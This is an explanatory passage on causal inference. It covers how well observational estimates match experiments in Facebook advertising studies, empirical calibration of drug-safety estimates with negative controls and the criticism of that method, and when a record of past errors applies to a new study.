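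*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table compares the experiments' median estimate of the percentage increase caused by the advertisements with the estimates from a machine-learning method and from propensity score matching.

| Outcome | Experiments | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
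| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The machine-learning method did better than matching, but its median estimate for final steps was still almost five times the experimental figure. Facebook tries to show advertisements to people who are likely to respond, and only people who are online can see them. For both reasons, people who saw an advertisement would probably have bought more than others even without seeing it. Adjusting for thousands of variables did not remove this difference.

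The contrast with the drug trials suggests that how closely a method's estimates match experiments depends on how people came to be treated. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs may have little reason to give one of them to healthier patients, but an advertising system chooses people partly because of what they are likely to do next. An analyst who judged a Facebook estimate by the record of studies that closely imitated drug trials would be far too confident.

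### Widening the interval to match past errors

If past errors follow a pattern, an analyst can try to correct for it. Martijn Schuemie, David Madigan and colleagues developed a method for this called *empirical calibration*, which uses negative controls instead of experiments. It has four steps:

1. Choose several dozen pairs of a drug and an outcome that the drug is not believed to affect.
2. Apply the same analysis to every pair. This gives an estimate yᵢ with a standard error sᵢ for each.
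3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the bias that best fit these results, assuming that yᵢ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + sᵢ².
4. For the new question, subtract μ from the estimate and use s² + σ² as its variance.

The last step applies the Bayesian formula for an interval that includes bias, but the mean and spread of the bias now come from data instead of the analyst's judgement. In practice, the calculation uses the logarithm of the risk ratio.

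Suppose the hospital with 2,000 patients analyses many treatments known to be useless and finds that the bias has a mean of 4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 8. If those analyses were as precise as the main one, about 64 per cent of the useless treatments would appear to have a statistically significant effect. Calibrating the main estimate for this bias lowers it from 20 points to 16 and widens its interval from about 16–24 points to about 0–32. The calibrated interval just includes the true effect in World 2, where the treatment does nothing, but not in World 3, where the treatment lowers recovery by 10 points.

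*Interpreting Observational Studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) applied three published study designs to negative controls. Far more than 5 per cent of the results were statistically significant, and calibration reduced the share to about 5 per cent. Schuemie and colleagues estimated that at least 54 per cent of significant findings in the literature they examined would no longer be significant after a similar correction.

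Negative controls show only how large the errors are when the true effect is zero. In 2018 Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues therefore created artificial positive controls by adding simulated cases of the outcome among people who took a drug, so they knew how much the risk had risen. The calibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. But the added cases could reproduce only confounding by variables in the database, not any hidden confounding.

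### The dispute over calibration

The bias in a new study may not resemble the biases in the controls. Researchers often study an effect because someone already suspects it, and that suspicion can change who gets the drug. Suppose doctors have heard that a painkiller may cause stomach bleeding, and avoid giving it to patients who have had ulcers. The patients who take it will then have a lower risk of bleeding to begin with than other patients, which hides some of the harm. Doctors don't consider ingrown toenails when choosing a painkiller, so a negative control with ingrown toenails as the outcome would not reveal this bias.

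Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of Empirical Calibration of p-Values Using Observational Data*, found that calibrated tests could produce false positives less often than their stated rate when the assumption was mildly violated, and more often when it was severely violated. Calibration also made real effects substantially harder to detect. The hospital example has the same problem, because the calibrated interval reaches zero in World 1 too, where the treatment raises recovery by 20 points.

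Those who favour calibration can reply that the ordinary interval is valid only if there is no bias. Negative controls show that the assumption of no bias is often badly wrong for the same database and analysis. Calibration requires the less demanding assumption that the bias in the new estimate resembles the biases in the negative controls. This is a good reason to prefer the calibrated interval, but it doesn't show that the interval contains the true effect 95 per cent of the time on the questions researchers care about.

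Researchers can check part of the assumption by leaving out some negative controls, calibrating on the rest and testing the result on those they left out. If the calibration works on those too, the errors carry over from one negative control to another, but the test doesn't show whether they carry over to a drug that doctors already suspect of causing harm.

### When past errors apply to a new case

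A record of past errors can support a precise claim if the new case resembles the old ones. Suppose an analyst has compared 19 observational estimates with experiments, and the new study is a random draw from the same collection of cases. Each of the 20 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the previous ones is 1 in 20. This requires no assumption about confounding or the shape of the error distribution.

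But the guarantee holds only on average over the whole collection. Suppose the bias has a mean of zero in every study, but a standard deviation of 3 points in 80 per cent of studies and 17 points in the other 20 per cent. If every study is as precise as the hospital's, an interval calibrated on all of them extends about 16 points either side of the estimate. It contains the true effect in about 93 per cent of studies overall, but in only 66 per cent of the second group. An analyst who suspects that a new study belongs to that group should not rely on the overall figure.

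*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives another case, besides the job-training and Windows data, in which a good record failed to carry over. It compares estimators on semi-synthetic data and on outcomes recorded before treatment in three randomised trials, where the true effect must be zero. The best estimator varied from one dataset to another.

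Fawkes and colleagues proved that even an experiment on the same treatment cannot show, without further assumptions, that an observational estimate is accurate for every kind of person. An experiment on a different treatment provides even less assurance.

Past experiments are a better guide to the accuracy of a new estimate when there are many of them on similar cases. In *Predictive Incrementality by Experimentation* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer treated each past Facebook advertising experiment as one data point. They trained a model to predict a campaign's effect from facts about the campaign, such as how many people bought something after clicking on the advertisement. The prediction errors were 48, 42 and 62 per cent of the average effect for early, middle and final steps towards a purchase. These errors are large, but much smaller than those of methods that adjusted for users'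 characteristics.

A company could choose at random which of its campaigns to test. If it ran experiments on 100 out of 1,000 campaigns, the other 900 would differ from them only by chance, so the errors in its observational estimates for the 100 would be a fair guide to the errors for the rest. Nobody chooses medical questions for trials in this way. A medical trial takes place only if someone will pay for it, enough patients agree to take part and random assignment is ethical. Questions without a trial often fail one of these conditions, so observational studies of them may have different biases from those in the benchmark studies.
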